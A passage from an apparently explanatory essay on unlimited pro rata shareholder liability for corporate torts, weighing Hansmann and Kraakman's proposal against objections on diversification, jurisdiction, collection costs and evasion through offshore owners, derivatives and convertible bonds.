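Diversification normally reduces an investor's risk, but under joint and several liability it can increase a rich investor's risk. Carney reports Leebron's argument that the most she can lose stays the same however many companies she invests in, while the chance of losing it rises with each one. If she owns one share in each of 50 companies like the one above, and their accidents are unrelated, she has about a 40% chance of being ruined. She would do better to invest in a few companies and watch them closely. She might also favour conglomerates, which spread risk inside one company, though investors can usually spread it more cheaply themselves.

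The pro rata rule makes diversification useful again. If an investor owns 50 shares in one company, she has a 1% chance of owing $450,000. If she owns one share in each of 50 companies, she has about a 40% chance of owing something, but usually only $9,000. On average, she owes $4,500 in both cases. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that she would need shares in more companies than she does today to be equally safe, because each accident would cost her more. People who can't afford that many shares could invest through a mutual fund or buy bonds instead.

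Fear of unlimited liability might lead some people to give up shares altogether. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that nearly all adults drive, although a bad accident could cost them everything they own, and few seem to think it worth buying exceptionally high insurance cover. Leebron worried that owning shares through a mutual fund would become expensive if small investors usually escaped payment, because victims can collect from a fund more easily than from thousands of small investors. Hansmann and Kraakman see little reason for anyone to leave the funds if victims can collect from small shareholders as well.

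### Watching managers and other shareholders

Joint and several liability would give shareholders a stake in one another's wealth, so Kaisanlahti expects existing owners to demand the power to turn away new shareholders poorer than themselves. The pro rata rule removes this problem.

Shareholders would still have more reason to watch managers, because an accident could now cost them $10 billion instead of $1 billion. Easterbrook and Fischel treat the extra watching as a cost, because diversified investors have neither the expertise nor much incentive to do it. An investor who does it well bears the whole expense, while the other shareholders receive most of the benefit. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that it would be no more wasteful than watching sales or debts, which shareholders already do. It might be cheaper, because liability insurers already assess such risks and could sell their assessments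 to the market.

Hansmann and Kraakman have the stronger argument on torts. If shareholders monitor the risk of default less closely, lenders can do some of the monitoring instead, but the neighbours of a dangerous plant cannot.

Rejecting a project with a positive net present value, meaning one whose expected returns are worth more today than its costs, is a loss to society only if those costs include the harm to victims. This weakens Easterbrook and Fischel's objection that managers would reject such projects, which they call a loss to society "by definition". The owners of the plant described earlier expect to keep $20 million from it, while society expects to lose $70 million. Under pro rata liability, diversified shareholders would still want managers to accept risky projects, but only those that remain worthwhile after paying for the harm.

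Easterbrook and Fischel also argue that shareholders of large companies are no better placed than lenders to bear the risk of failure. If they were, lenders and companies could easily agree to make shareholders liable, just as lenders to small companies often ask the owners for personal guarantees, yet they rarely do. This is good evidence about lenders, but tort victims never had the chance to negotiate. Easterbrook and Fischel call the risk that falls on victims "a real cost of limited liability". They expect companies' insurance to reduce it, though they accept that policies exclude very large losses.

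### Large stakes in risky companies

Takeovers would still be harder under the pro rata rule because a buyer would bear more risk as her stake grew, even though her wealth would no longer affect what a share is worth to her.

Suppose an investor has $2 billion, including a tenth of the shares in the $1 billion company. Under limited liability, an accident costs her $99 million, about 5% of her wealth. Under the pro rata rule, she loses shares worth $90 million and owes another $900 million, for a total of about half her wealth. The lower share price compensates her for the average loss but not for the risk of losing so much at once. A diversified fund pays the same $900 a share but faces little of that risk, so a cautious investor would have less reason to build up a large stake.

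Shareholders with large stakes often watch managers closely or replace them, which benefits all the other shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that they expect unlimited liability to lead to fewer large stakes in risky companies and lower takeover premiums, the extra amounts buyers pay for control. Carney cites evidence that large stakes tend to arise where watching managers is most valuable, so the companies that lost these owners might be ones that needed them.

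They still think the loss would probably be small compared with the benefit of making risky companies pay for their harms. It would affect only unusually dangerous companies, and even for them the expected liability would usually be much smaller than the ordinary gains and losses from taking control of a business. A controlling shareholder can also make the company safer, whereas a small one can only sell. If takeovers became too rare, states could relax the laws that protect managers against them. These arguments don't quantify the loss, and they are weakest for a company like the one in the example, where the expected assessment is 10% of the share price.

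### From shareholders to managers

A shareholder with a few hundred shares doesn't decide how a chemical plant is run, so making her liable will prevent accidents only if it changes what managers do or which companies exist.

Unlimited liability would influence managers partly through the share price. The $20 million safety measure described earlier saves the owners $5 million under limited liability, so installing it lowers the total value of the company's shares by $15 million. Under the pro rata rule, it saves them $50 million, so installing it raises that value by $30 million. Investors would want to know about such measures because they would affect share prices much more than they do now. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore expect managers and outside analysts to supply far more information about hazards.

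Paying managers in shares strengthens this effect. An executive who owns 0.1% of the shares loses $15,000 by installing the measure under limited liability and gains $30,000 under the pro rata rule. Managers who own no shares still have some reason to care about the share price, because a low price can attract a takeover.

Liability could also affect companies by raising their cost of capital. Founders who sell half of the company's million shares raise $495 million under limited liability and $450 million under the pro rata rule. Some hazardous businesses would therefore never start, and others would be smaller. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that the rule would curb overinvestment in hazardous industries in this way even if shareholders had no influence over managers.

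### Whether shareholders need control

Hansmann and Kraakman reject the common view that it is pointless to charge shareholders for decisions they do not control. They give the example of a company that has $2 billion in net assets and causes $3 billion of harm. If lack of control excuses the shareholders from paying the last $1 billion, it should also excuse them from the first $2 billion, because their shares become worthless when the company pays that sum. The same would be true of a $200 million judgment, which reduces the value of the shares by $200 million. Applied consistently, this reasoning would require abolishing tort liability for public companies altogether, which few people want.

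The two kinds of loss may affect managers differently, however. A judgment the company can pay takes money that managers could have spent on growth, and if a judgment bankrupts the company, they may lose their jobs. Damages beyond what the company can pay take nothing more from them as managers. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that someone could consistently think managers care about the first $2 billion and not about the rest, but only by believing that managers do not respond to shareholders at all. On that view, public companies would behave as if they were nonprofit organisations. Hansmann and Kraakman call this "not a completely indefensible position" but think most of the evidence is against it.

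*Does Control Make a Difference?*, an article in the *Modern Law Review*, objects on moral grounds that how much control shareholders have affects their duty to compensate victims, so some shareholders should be liable but a general pro rata rule is not justified. Hansmann and Kraakman's example does not fully answer this objection. An investor who buys shares has agreed to risk the price she paid, and showing that she owes more takes a further argument. One possible argument is that she receives her part of the profits from the dangerous activity however little control she has.

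### Index funds and other diversified owners

Diversified owners are well placed to bear assessments, but they may do little to prevent the accidents. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, usually in proportion to market value. It does not study each company's hazards, and it cannot sell a dangerous company's shares while the company stays on the list. The fund pays the price set by other traders, who have to work out how much the danger reduces the shares' value.

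The fund can still vote and talk to managers, but the firm that runs it earns little by doing so. Suppose the fund owns 5% of the company and charges its investors 0.05% of their assets each year. Under the pro rata rule, persuading the company to install the safety measure would be worth $1.5 million to the fund's investors, but the firm would collect only another $750 a year in fees. Under limited liability, the measure would cost the investors $750,000, so the rule changes what they should want. It gives the firm hardly any reason to spend money on one company, though a general policy on how to vote at every hazardous company would cost less per company.

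A fund that owns the whole market has another reason to care about accidents, even under limited liability, because it also owns companies that an accident might damage. But injuries to people who own no shares do not affect its returns unless someone has to pay for them.

Several Canadian provinces gave limited liability to investors in income trusts, a type of publicly traded business whose investors had previously faced unlimited liability. *Does Limited Liability Matter?* (not the paper on British banks with the same title) found that institutions then owned more of the trusts. The trusts also raised more outside money, invested more and became riskier. Easterbrook and Fischel would expect the extra investment, and Hansmann and Kraakman would expect the extra risk. The results suggest that large investors considered liability when deciding what to own, but they do not show that these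 investors had made managers more careful before the change.

### Managers who become too cautious

Managers may also respond too strongly. A shareholder can own shares in fifty companies, but a manager usually has one job, and much of her experience may be useful only at that company. Easterbrook and Fischel use this difference to explain why companies buy insurance even though their shareholders could spread the risk themselves. In 1990 an underwriter at Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman that the most liability cover any company could buy outside specialty markets was $400 million to $500 million, and that most of the 500 largest American companies had less than $200 million. Such policies protect a large company's earnings and working capital, but they are too small to save it from a catastrophic judgment.

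If managers are already too afraid of accidents, unlimited liability could make them reject useful projects. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt this would happen often. Many catastrophic harms appear ten or twenty years after the decisions that caused them, when the managers have moved on. Fear for their jobs therefore gives managers little reason to prevent such harms, but a fall in today's share price might give them more.

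For accidents that happen sooner, the rule mainly increases how much shareholders lose in a bankruptcy, rather than how often companies go bankrupt. A manager who expects to lose her job either way has no more to fear from a $10 billion judgment than from a $2 billion one. Her shareholders, who had little reason to want the safety measure under limited liability, would now want it too. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore expect the rule to bring the interests of cautious managers and their shareholders closer together.

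There are two exceptions. Victims who could collect from shareholders would have less reason to accept a settlement that lets the company survive, so some companies that now settle would go bankrupt instead. Managers who own many shares would also owe assessments themselves. The executive with 0.1% of the company has shares worth $900,000 and would owe $9 million after an accident, which might make her more cautious than the company's diversified shareholders want. The company could reduce this problem by paying her a cash bonus tied to the share price. The bonus would fall as the company's expected liabilities rose, but it would not make her a shareholder.

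## Suing and collecting from thousands of shareholders

These effects on share prices and managers depend on investors expecting to pay. If victims cannot sue the shareholders, or would spend more on suing than they recover, traders will ignore the excess damages and the pro rata rule will work much like limited liability. Alexander (1992), in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens*, made this objection. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, she argued that no American state could make the rule work on its own, because the law of the company's home state would govern its shareholders' liability and the courts where the accident happened would have no power over shareholders living elsewhere. Even without those obstacles, many victims would have to collect from many shareholders.

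Hansmann and Kraakman answer with two hypothetical companies. In the first example, a widower in Massachusetts has put all his savings into Flexxon, a Delaware oil company worth $30 billion. He knows little about it except its good reputation. Flexxon does no regular business in Illinois, but it spills oil there while shipping it down the Mississippi, and the Illinois courts award the victims $40 billion under a novel legal theory. Everyone agrees that the victims can take all of Flexxon's assets, which leaves the widower with nothing.

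The second company is Union Carbicide, whose chemical plant in Illinois caused $10 billion of harm in the earlier example. The investor with $50,000 of its shares also lives in Massachusetts, but she has $100 million and knows that the company saves money on safety. She also knows that Illinois has adopted pro rata liability and that Delaware, the company's home state, has responded by confirming limited liability. On Alexander's view, as Hansmann and Kraakman describe it, Delaware law would govern shareholder liability. The victims would get the subsidiary's $20 million, and the investor's shares would keep most of their value.

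An Illinois court could therefore ruin the widower but could not hold liable a rich investor who knew of the danger. This contrast weakens the idea that it is unfair for a distant court to impose losses on shareholders, but pro rata liability is still just as harsh. Flexxon's damages exceed its value by a third, so if the widower's savings were $300,000, the pro rata rule would charge him another $100,000 that he does not have.

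### Which state's law applies

American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, such as shareholder voting. Alexander argued that this "internal affairs doctrine" also covers shareholders' liability for torts, and that the Constitution may require this. She relied on the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential but non-binding summary of American law. Under one of its sections, the law of the state of incorporation determines what shareholders owe the company's "creditors for corporate debts".

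Hansmann and Kraakman think this phrase should cover only creditors who chose to deal with the company. A lender needs to know in advance whose assets stand behind a loan, and can learn this from the law of a single state. Comments elsewhere in the *Restatement* also distinguish internal matters from acts that affect outsiders, including torts. According to these comments, there is no reason why different states' laws should not govern those acts.

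They also ask what would happen if Delaware limited a company's own tort liability to the par value of its shares, which most companies set at zero. They assume nobody would seriously expect Illinois to respect that limit. A Delaware law that lets a parent put its dangerous plant in a subsidiary with almost no other assets has much the same effect, so they doubt it deserves more respect.

The Supreme Court faced a similar conflict in *Pinney v. Nelson* (1901) and *Thomas v. Matthiessen* (1914). At the time, California made shareholders liable pro rata for their company's debts, even if the company was incorporated in another state. In both cases, the Court let California apply this rule to out-of-state shareholders of companies whose home states limited shareholders' liability. The company in *Thomas* was incorporated in Arizona, and its charter and an agreement among its founders said that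 shareholders would not be personally liable. The Court gave these terms no effect because the founders had planned, in the same agreement, for the company to do business in California.

Alexander thought the shareholders in these cases could be understood to have accepted California law. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that the shareholder in *Thomas* had done everything possible to avoid it. Both are partly right, since that shareholder rejected the liability but knew where the company would operate. The widower did not know where Flexxon operated, so *Thomas* is a better precedent against founders and parent companies than against small investors.

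In a 1983 case about a foreign government's bank, the Supreme Court said that "different conflicts principles apply" when the rights of people outside the corporation are at issue. Hansmann and Kraakman still concede that a state's power to regulate companies from other states is not well settled.

The internal affairs doctrine remains strong in disputes inside a company. In 2025 the New York Court of Appeals rejected a shareholder's argument, made in a suit on behalf of the British bank Barclays, that a 64-year-old New York statute displaced the doctrine (Cahill, *New York Court of Appeals Rejects Challenge to the Internal Affairs Doctrine*, 2025). The case concerned who may sue a company's managers, not what shareholders owe to people outside the company. But it suggests that a state adopting pro rata liability should say expressly that the rule covers companies incorporated elsewhere.

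### Power over shareholders in other states

Even if Illinois law applies, an Illinois court needs personal jurisdiction, which is legal power over the defendant. Under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, a defendant from another state must usually have enough contact with Illinois to make the suit fair. If she does not, her home state's courts need not enforce an Illinois judgment against her.

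Alexander argues that a passive shareholder lacks such contact with Illinois because she does not control what the company does there. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that people buy shares to profit from the company's business wherever it operates. If the rule covers only future torts, investors who dislike the risk can buy bonds or diversified funds instead. A shareholder also would not have to defend herself in Illinois, because the company would do that for everyone.

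The two sides also disagree about precedent. In *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977), the Supreme Court held that owning shares in a Delaware company did not by itself give Delaware's courts power over the owners. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that the shares in that case were unrelated to the claim, whereas under their rule owning the shares creates the liability. In *World-Wide Volkswagen v. Woodson* (1980), the Court held that Oklahoma could not exercise jurisdiction over a New York dealer who had sold a car that later crashed in Oklahoma. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that the dealer no longer owned the car, while Union Carbide's shareholders own the plant.

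Legally, the subsidiary owns the plant, the parent owns the subsidiary, and the investor owns shares in the parent. Hansmann and Kraakman consider this distinction arbitrary for deciding where someone can be sued. But a company is a separate legal person from its shareholders, so a court may require more than a share purchase to take jurisdiction over an investor. It can more easily take jurisdiction over the parent, especially if the parent made the decisions about safety at the plant.

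### *Mallory* and *Fuld*

Two recent U.S. Supreme Court decisions bear on the question, although neither involved shareholders' liability. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co.* (2023), a former freight-car mechanic sued the railway in Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania requires out-of-state companies that register to do business there to accept that its courts can hear any claim against them. Five justices held that this requirement does not violate due process, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Decides Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023) explains.

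If Illinois had a similar law, its courts could hear suits against a parent company that registered there, and Hansmann and Kraakman expect their rule to apply mainly to parents. A parent might avoid this by registering only its subsidiary. Individual shareholders do not register, and *Mallory* does not settle whether a company can consent for them or whether a state can treat buying shares as consent.

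The decision is also a weak basis for going further. Justice Alito cast the fifth vote but agreed only on the facts of the case, according to LexBlog's *Supreme Court Rejects Due Process Clause Challenge to Pennsylvania Statute* (2023). He suggested that Pennsylvania's law might conflict with the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits how far states may burden interstate trade. A law that reached investors in every state would be more open to that objection. In dissent, Justice Barrett complained that states could now "manufacture 'consent'" (Howe, *Court upholds state corporate registration law in major personal jurisdiction case*, 2023).

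In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), all nine justices upheld a federal statute that gave American courts jurisdiction over the PLO and the Palestinian Authority in terrorism cases. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules On Fifth Amendment Due Process Analysis* (2025), the Court held that the Fifth Amendment does not limit federal courts in the same way the Fourteenth limits state courts.

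Congress could therefore probably let one federal court hear claims against shareholders throughout the United States, even those with no contacts with Illinois. This is uncertain because the Court declined to say how far this power extends. According to SCOTUSblog's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization*, the Court also relied on the statute's connection to sensitive foreign policy, which a chemical leak in Illinois does not have. That difference may matter more for foreign shareholders than for Americans.

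*Fuld* does not help a state that acts alone. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* reports that a federal appeals court has since held that even the local courts of the District of Columbia must still apply the older contacts test.

### A billion small claims

If each of Union Carbicide's shareholders owned $50,000 of the $5 billion parent, there would be 100,000 of them. The 10,000 victims have awards averaging $1 million. After the company has paid what it can, the shareholders together owe each victim about $498,000, which is about $5 from each shareholder. If every victim had to sue every shareholder, there would be a billion claims for about $5 each.

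Nobody would bring such claims separately. The total excess damages would also be uncertain until courts had decided every victim's case, so a shareholder who paid early might pay too much or too little. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that Alexander is probably right about the complexity of cases with many victims, but they reply that torts will rarely bankrupt a company with many shareholders, and that victims have a strong incentive to combine their suits or their efforts to collect. They add that some complexity may be worth accepting for better incentives.

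American courts once dealt with part of the problem through the creditors' bill, in which all the creditors sued together and one court decided what the company and its shareholders owed. Carney explains that the decision bound even shareholders in other states, who could then raise only personal defences, such as how many shares they held. But the creditors still had to collect from anyone who refused to pay. This is one reason LoPucki prefers to let victims sue a company's controllers, which would usually take a single lawsuit.

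A federal statute could replace most of this with a single proceeding. It could apply the same liability rule in every state, give one court power over all American shareholders, and have that court distribute the money among the victims. In 1992, Alexander agreed with Hansmann and Kraakman that this was the better route. She described federal legislation that she thought constitutional and compatible with other reforms of mass tort suits. Hansmann and Kraakman disagreed with her only about whether states could experiment before Congress acted. *Fuld* strengthens the case for a federal statute.

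### The size of an assessment

Even with a single proceeding, collecting the money may cost more than it brings in. Leebron thought that collection "would not be worth it" in almost every case, and that investors would therefore largely ignore the risk of an assessment. Hansmann and Kraakman say that Leebron did not explain this assumption, but that it was apparently the main reason Leebron favoured keeping limited liability for publicly traded companies.

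They answer first that most shareholders could pay. In the earlier example, the investor with $5,000 of her $100,000 portfolio in one company loses $25,000 if damages reach five times the company's value, which is their rough upper limit.

That loss includes her original $5,000 if the limit refers to total damages. But Hansmann and Kraakman wrote of costs exceeding the company's value by a multiple of five, which could also mean that the excess alone is five times that value. She would then owe $25,000 and lose $30,000 in all.

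Both calculations assume that the victims can recover the company's full value. A company's share price may reflect its reputation and expected growth, which can disappear after a disaster. If total damages are five times the company's value but its assets sell for only half that value, the investor owes $22,500 and loses $27,500 in total.

Hansmann and Kraakman compare such losses to ordinary falls in the stock market. The amounts are similar, but an investor whose shares fall in value can wait for them to recover. An assessment must be paid in cash, so she may have to sell other investments.

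### When a small shareholder is worth pursuing

A collector gains by pursuing a shareholder if the assessment, multiplied by the chance of collecting it, exceeds the cost of the attempt:

chance of payment × assessment > cost of pursuit.

The next table shows the smallest holding worth pursuing at three assumed costs, if half of the shareholders pay when pursued and the company's full value goes to the victims. That payment rate is close to the 50.8% that Carney reports for old assessments on American bank shareholders. $50 might cover a written demand, $500 a simple court order and $5,000 a contested case.

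| Cost of pursuing one shareholder | Damages are twice the company's value | Damages are five times its value | Damages are ten times its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $100 | $25 | $11 |
| $500 | $1,000 | $250 | $111 |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | $2,500 | $1,111 |

Leebron's view fits cases in which the damages only slightly exceed the company's value. If they exceed it by 10%, a shareholder owes ten cents for each dollar of shares, and if pursuing each shareholder costs $500, only holdings above $10,000 are worth pursuing. After a much larger disaster, even small holdings are worth pursuing unless most shareholders contest the claims.

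Hansmann and Kraakman expect few of them to do so. A court could run the whole collection, as bankruptcy trustees already collect from the hundreds or thousands of people who owe money to a failed company. In most cases the only question would be whether someone held shares on the liability date. The court could warn shareholders that anyone who refused to pay, or contested the bill and lost, would also owe the cost of collection. If half of those pursued eventually paid both the bill and that cost, the smallest holding worth pursuing would fall by half. The trustee could also sell small claims to a collection agency at a discount.

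They admit that it would be unwise to underestimate lawyers' ingenuity, and they expect disputes about jurisdiction and choice of law to be among the most troublesome. If a shareholder can plausibly argue that the court lacks jurisdiction over her, a $50 claim can cost $5,000 to litigate. A federal statute would therefore reduce both legal uncertainty and the cost of collection.

### Collecting from large shareholders first

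The rule can work even if many small shareholders never pay. In 1990, institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds owned about 48% of the shares in the 1,000 largest American companies. At that percentage, Union Carbicide's institutional shareholders would owe about $2.4 billion of the $4.98 billion. Institutions are easy to find and can pay, so refusing would gain them little.

The $20 million safety measure from the earlier examples saves shareholders $5 million if victims collect nothing from them and $50 million if victims collect everything. Liability therefore gives shareholders a financial reason to adopt the measure once victims can expect to collect more than a third of the excess damages. If victims collected only the institutions' 48%, the measure would save shareholders about $27 million.

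Partial collection, however, might lead investors to rearrange their ownership. If courts never pursued holdings below $1,000, shares in those holdings would be worth more to their owners than shares in larger ones. Carney objects more generally that Hansmann and Kraakman gave no evidence that the benefits of their rule exceed its transaction costs. The calculations here suggest that collection could be worthwhile after a catastrophe, but they use assumed rather than measured costs.

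Hansmann and Kraakman also hoped that insurers or brokers would sell small investors portfolio insurance, which would pay any assessment on their shares. A trustee could then collect from a few insurers instead of thousands of individuals. They thought even unlimited cover might be affordable because catastrophic judgments are rare and small investors would owe only a small part of each one. British motorists already had to carry unlimited cover for personal injuries. But investors who don't expect anyone to pursue them have little reason to pay a premium, so portfolio insurance would make collection cheaper only if investors already believed that courts would make them pay.

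### Shares held through brokers

Electronic records have made it much easier to find out who owned shares on a given day, but the company usually does not have the complete list. Most investors in American public companies hold their shares through a broker or bank. The company's register typically names a nominee of the Depository Trust Company, which holds shares for these brokers and banks. To find the investors, a court would need the depository's list of brokers and banks, and then each one's list of customers.

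Finding out who owned shares on the liability date is manageable if the records still exist. A judgment may come many years after that date, so a statute would need to require brokers to save their customer lists as soon as managers announced the date or a court set one. It would also need a rule for shares that someone borrows and then sells, because the lender and the buyer may both appear to own them.

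Brokers could help collect from shareholders as well as identify them. The investor with the $100,000 portfolio may hold her other $95,000 of investments in the same account, and a statute could let the court collect her assessment from that account. This might cost far less than suing her, but it would require a clear rule that the customer, not the broker, owes the money. A foreign bank in the chain could still prevent the court from learning the customer's name.

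## Moving shares to owners who cannot be made to pay

Even a cheap and well-run collection will bring in little if the shares have moved to people who cannot or will not pay. Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, argued that they would move, and that the pro rata rule would therefore change very little. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, who replied in the same issue of the *Yale Law Journal*, Grundfest accepted for the sake of argument that shareholders should bear the excess damages and disputed only whether the law could make them. The argument has three steps:

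1. Shares in companies with high expected tort costs move to investors from whom nobody can collect. Some of these investors live abroad, and others hold too few shares to be worth suing.
2. Assessable shareholders, from whom a court can in practice collect, keep mostly to safer companies.
3. Both groups then trade derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, until their portfolios carry about the same risks and returns as under limited liability.

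Dangerous companies could then raise money almost as cheaply as before, and their victims would still go unpaid.

### The same share in two portfolios

The company in the earlier examples has a million shares, $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident. Each share is worth $900 to an assessable investor. An investor abroad, whose home courts refuse to enforce the assessment, would pay up to $990, the same as under limited liability. If they trade at $950, the seller is $50 better off and the buyer $40. Their joint gain of $90 comes out of the victims' expected compensation. If all the shares are sold this way, the $20 million safety measure, which would have saved assessable owners $50 million, would save the new owners only $5 million.

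The reason to sell grows with the danger:

| Chance of an accident | Value of a share to an assessable investor | Value to an investor who will never pay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $990 | $999 | $9 |
| 1% | $900 | $990 | $90 |
| 5% | $500 | $950 | $450 |
| 10% | $0 | $900 | $900 |

Shareholders who can be made to pay would therefore sell fastest at the companies where the rule matters most. The liability date does not prevent these sales, because managers do not have to announce claims until they know the claims are highly probable.

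The buyers need enough money to buy most of the company, and a cautious buyer will want a discount for putting much of her wealth into dangerous businesses. If the chance of an accident is 1%, she cannot outbid an assessable investor if she wants a discount of more than $90 on the share. But the discount may be small. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that oil, chemicals, pharmaceuticals and tobacco have little in common apart from their exposure to tort claims, so someone who owned only such shares could still diversify fairly well.

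A total return swap illustrates the third step. A pension fund sells its shares to an offshore investor, who promises to pay the fund all dividends and any rise in the share price. In return, the fund pays interest on the value of the shares and compensates the investor for any fall in the price. After an accident, the fund pays the investor the full fall in the price, as much as it would have lost as a shareholder under limited liability. The assessment of $9,000 a share goes to the offshore investor, who does not pay it.

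Hansmann and Kraakman consider this step largely irrelevant. Derivatives do no harm and help to spread the risk if assessable investors keep most of the shares, and the rule fails with or without them if those investors don't. But swaps could enlarge the pool of buyers on which the first step depends, because the offshore investor in the swap bears no share-price risk and so needs no discount for holding a large stake.

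Hansmann and Kraakman's exemption for contracts that outsiders write does not clearly cover this swap, because one party is a shareholder. A court might therefore treat the pension fund as the real owner. If a bank sells the swap instead and hedges through a second contract with the offshore investor, the court would have to trace both contracts before it could hold the fund liable.

### Convertible bonds and single-company funds

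A company could also keep its investors but change what they own. Grundfest expected dangerous companies to issue few shares and raise most of their money from debt and substitutes for shares, such as convertible bonds and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price).

Suppose the company replaces $900 million of its shares with convertible bonds. The bondholders still profit if the company does well, because they can exchange their bonds for shares, but as lenders they owe nothing after an accident. They are also repaid before the victims, so the owners of the remaining 100,000 shares owe $9.9 billion, or $99,000 a share. If the chance of an accident is 1%, a share is worth nothing to an investor who can be made to pay and $990 to one who will never pay. Investors beyond the reach of the courts could now buy all the shares for $99 million, a tenth of what they would have needed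 before.

Hansmann and Kraakman reply that substitutes for shares concentrate liability on fewer people rather than removing it. They think replacing 50% or even 90% of a large company's shares might save nothing, as long as hundreds or thousands of assessable shareholders remain. The example suggests that those shareholders would have good reason to sell. Concentrating liability therefore does little harm by itself, but it makes the later move to offshore owners much cheaper.

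Courts would count convertible bonds used for evasion as shares at their stated conversion rate, so if the bonds in the example convert into 900,000 shares, the bondholders would owe nine-tenths of the excess damages. Courts might also treat some ordinary debt as shares, for example when directors who own no shares hold large amounts of debt that ranks behind the company's other loans.

Grundfest objected that it would be "trivially easy" for a company to find a respectable reason for issuing such securities, chiefly that they raise money more cheaply than shares. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that a court would not be persuaded when the saving plainly came from the victims. They also think evasion on a useful scale would be hard to hide. A company that eliminated the market for its shares would lose the basis for pricing bonds convertible into them, and bondholders who bore nearly all the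 risk would demand control.

This is persuasive for a company that keeps only a small fraction of its shares in friendly hands, but less so for one that replaces half its shares, since many honest companies do the same. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that courts might not always see through such a scheme, and they rely partly on the fear that a court might. That fear also burdens people who buy convertible bonds for ordinary reasons. In their 1991 article, they had warned that courts might undermine the legitimate uses of debt if they often treated it as shares.

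An investment bank could try something similar from outside the company. It would set up a fund that owns only shares in one dangerous company, and finance it by selling debt and warrants. After an accident, the fund could not pay its assessment, and it would have no shareholders of its own to whom the liability could pass.

Hansmann and Kraakman argue that because the fund has no purpose except evasion, a court should charge everyone who put money into it, roughly in proportion to the amount. If the fund spent $100 million on shares at $900 each, it would owe $1 billion after the accident. Investors who had paid $80 million for its debt would owe $800 million, and those who had paid $20 million for its warrants would owe $200 million. Few people would invest if they knew this beforehand. American courts defeated comparable schemes before the 1930s, when shareholders of a failed bank could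 owe a limited extra sum. A fund that mixes one dangerous company with many safe ones would be harder to condemn, but it would also have more assets to pay with.

### Foreign shareholders and the 60% rule

Grundfest also expected small domestic shareholders to avoid paying because collecting from them would cost too much. Hansmann and Kraakman would address this with a federal collection procedure. They regard foreign shareholders as the most difficult case because no change in American law can make a foreign court enforce an American judgment. LoPucki credits Grundfest with identifying the problem and would bar controllers with unpaid judgments from doing business in the United States.

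Hansmann and Kraakman suggest regulating who owns companies in industries, such as chemicals and pharmaceuticals, where the possible harm is large enough to make foreign ownership an attractive way to escape liability. The government would identify these industries, and at least 60% of each company's owners would have to be US residents, institutions with substantial or well-diversified assets in the US, or investors in countries that had agreed by treaty to let American courts decide such claims. Hansmann and Kraakman write of 60% of shareholders, but the figure only makes sense as a percentage of shares, since under a head count one foreign owner could hold half the company.

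They chose 60% arbitrarily and thought 50% or 80% might prove better. If victims could collect 60% of the excess damages, the $20 million safety measure would save shareholders $32 million, so they would want it. Shareholders would not want a $35 million measure, even though it would prevent $50 million of expected harm.

The share price might give managers a stronger incentive than this calculation implies. If the rule limits how many shares foreigners can buy, the company needs assessable investors to buy the rest, and they will pay only $900. Managers who care about the share price would then act as if every shareholder could pay. Foreigners who got shares would gain an average of $90 on each.

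A company could escape the 60% rule by buying a very large amount of liability insurance. Hansmann and Kraakman would set the required amount crudely and on the high side, for example at a large multiple of the capital invested in the company, so that nearly every company would prefer to keep enough assessable shareholders. In the example, $10 billion of cover would cost $100 million if the insurer charged only for expected losses. After paying the premium, the company would be worth $900 million to any owner, at home or abroad. That is no more than it is worth to assessable shareholders without insurance, so owners would gain nothing by moving the shares. Insurers might refuse to sell so much cover at any price, in which case the company would have to meet the ownership requirement.

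Grundfest objected that foreigners could set up an American fund that invested only in one dangerous company, and the fund would count as a resident. Hansmann and Kraakman agree, and would count a fund as American only to the extent that its own investors are, unless it has enough other assets to pay. Grundfest also thought the rule might violate treaties that promise foreign companies treatment "no less favorable" than American companies receive. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that the rule would only remove an advantage that American-owned companies would not have, the chance to leave victims uncompensated. This explains the rule's purpose, but the rule still accepts every American resident and only some foreigners, so whether it violates a treaty would depend on that treaty's wording.

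Keeping track of the owners is the larger practical burden. Collecting assessments requires a list of shareholders for one day, but a company subject to the 60% rule must know throughout the year where the investors who hold its shares through brokers live. Hansmann and Kraakman describe the reporting costs as modest and expect most foreigners to avoid them by investing through American funds. They do not say what should happen when trading pushes a company below 60%. The company might have to refuse to register new foreign owners or force some to sell, and either would interfere with free trading in its shares.

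A further refinement, for companies with, say, 20% to 40% foreign ownership, would make shareholders within the reach of American courts owe all the excess damages, including the foreigners' part. If foreigners owned 30% of the company in the example, the assessment on each of the other shares would rise from $9,000 to about $12,900. The company would then have a reason to compensate its assessable shareholders with higher dividends. This protects victims better, but an investor's risk would again depend partly on who owned the other shares, as it does under joint and several liability.

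The company itself may also be foreign. In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman worried that a country with limited liability could become home to thinly funded companies that do dangerous work elsewhere and undercut competitors that pay for their harms. The United States could refuse to let such companies do certain kinds of business, or make them insure against the largest harm they were likely to cause. As with the 60% rule, the main purpose of the insurance would be to encourage the alternative, which here is incorporating in a country that enforces judgments against shareholders.

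These measures would not protect American manufacturers from competitors who do their damage abroad. Grundfest suggested that the higher cost of American goods might be as serious a problem as the movement of shares. Hansmann and Kraakman again answer that an unfair burden is a reason to change tort law, not to keep limited liability. If other countries subsidise their exports at the expense of their workers or environment, they think the United States would do better to accept this than to copy it.

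### High rollers

Shares can also end up beyond the victims' reach without leaving the country. Hansmann and Kraakman call an owner a high roller if she has few other assets and takes over risky shares because victims could collect little from her. She would normally finance most of the business with debt. Under the pro rata rule, debt no longer protects a wealthy owner, but it still helps a high roller by letting her control a business worth many times her own wealth.

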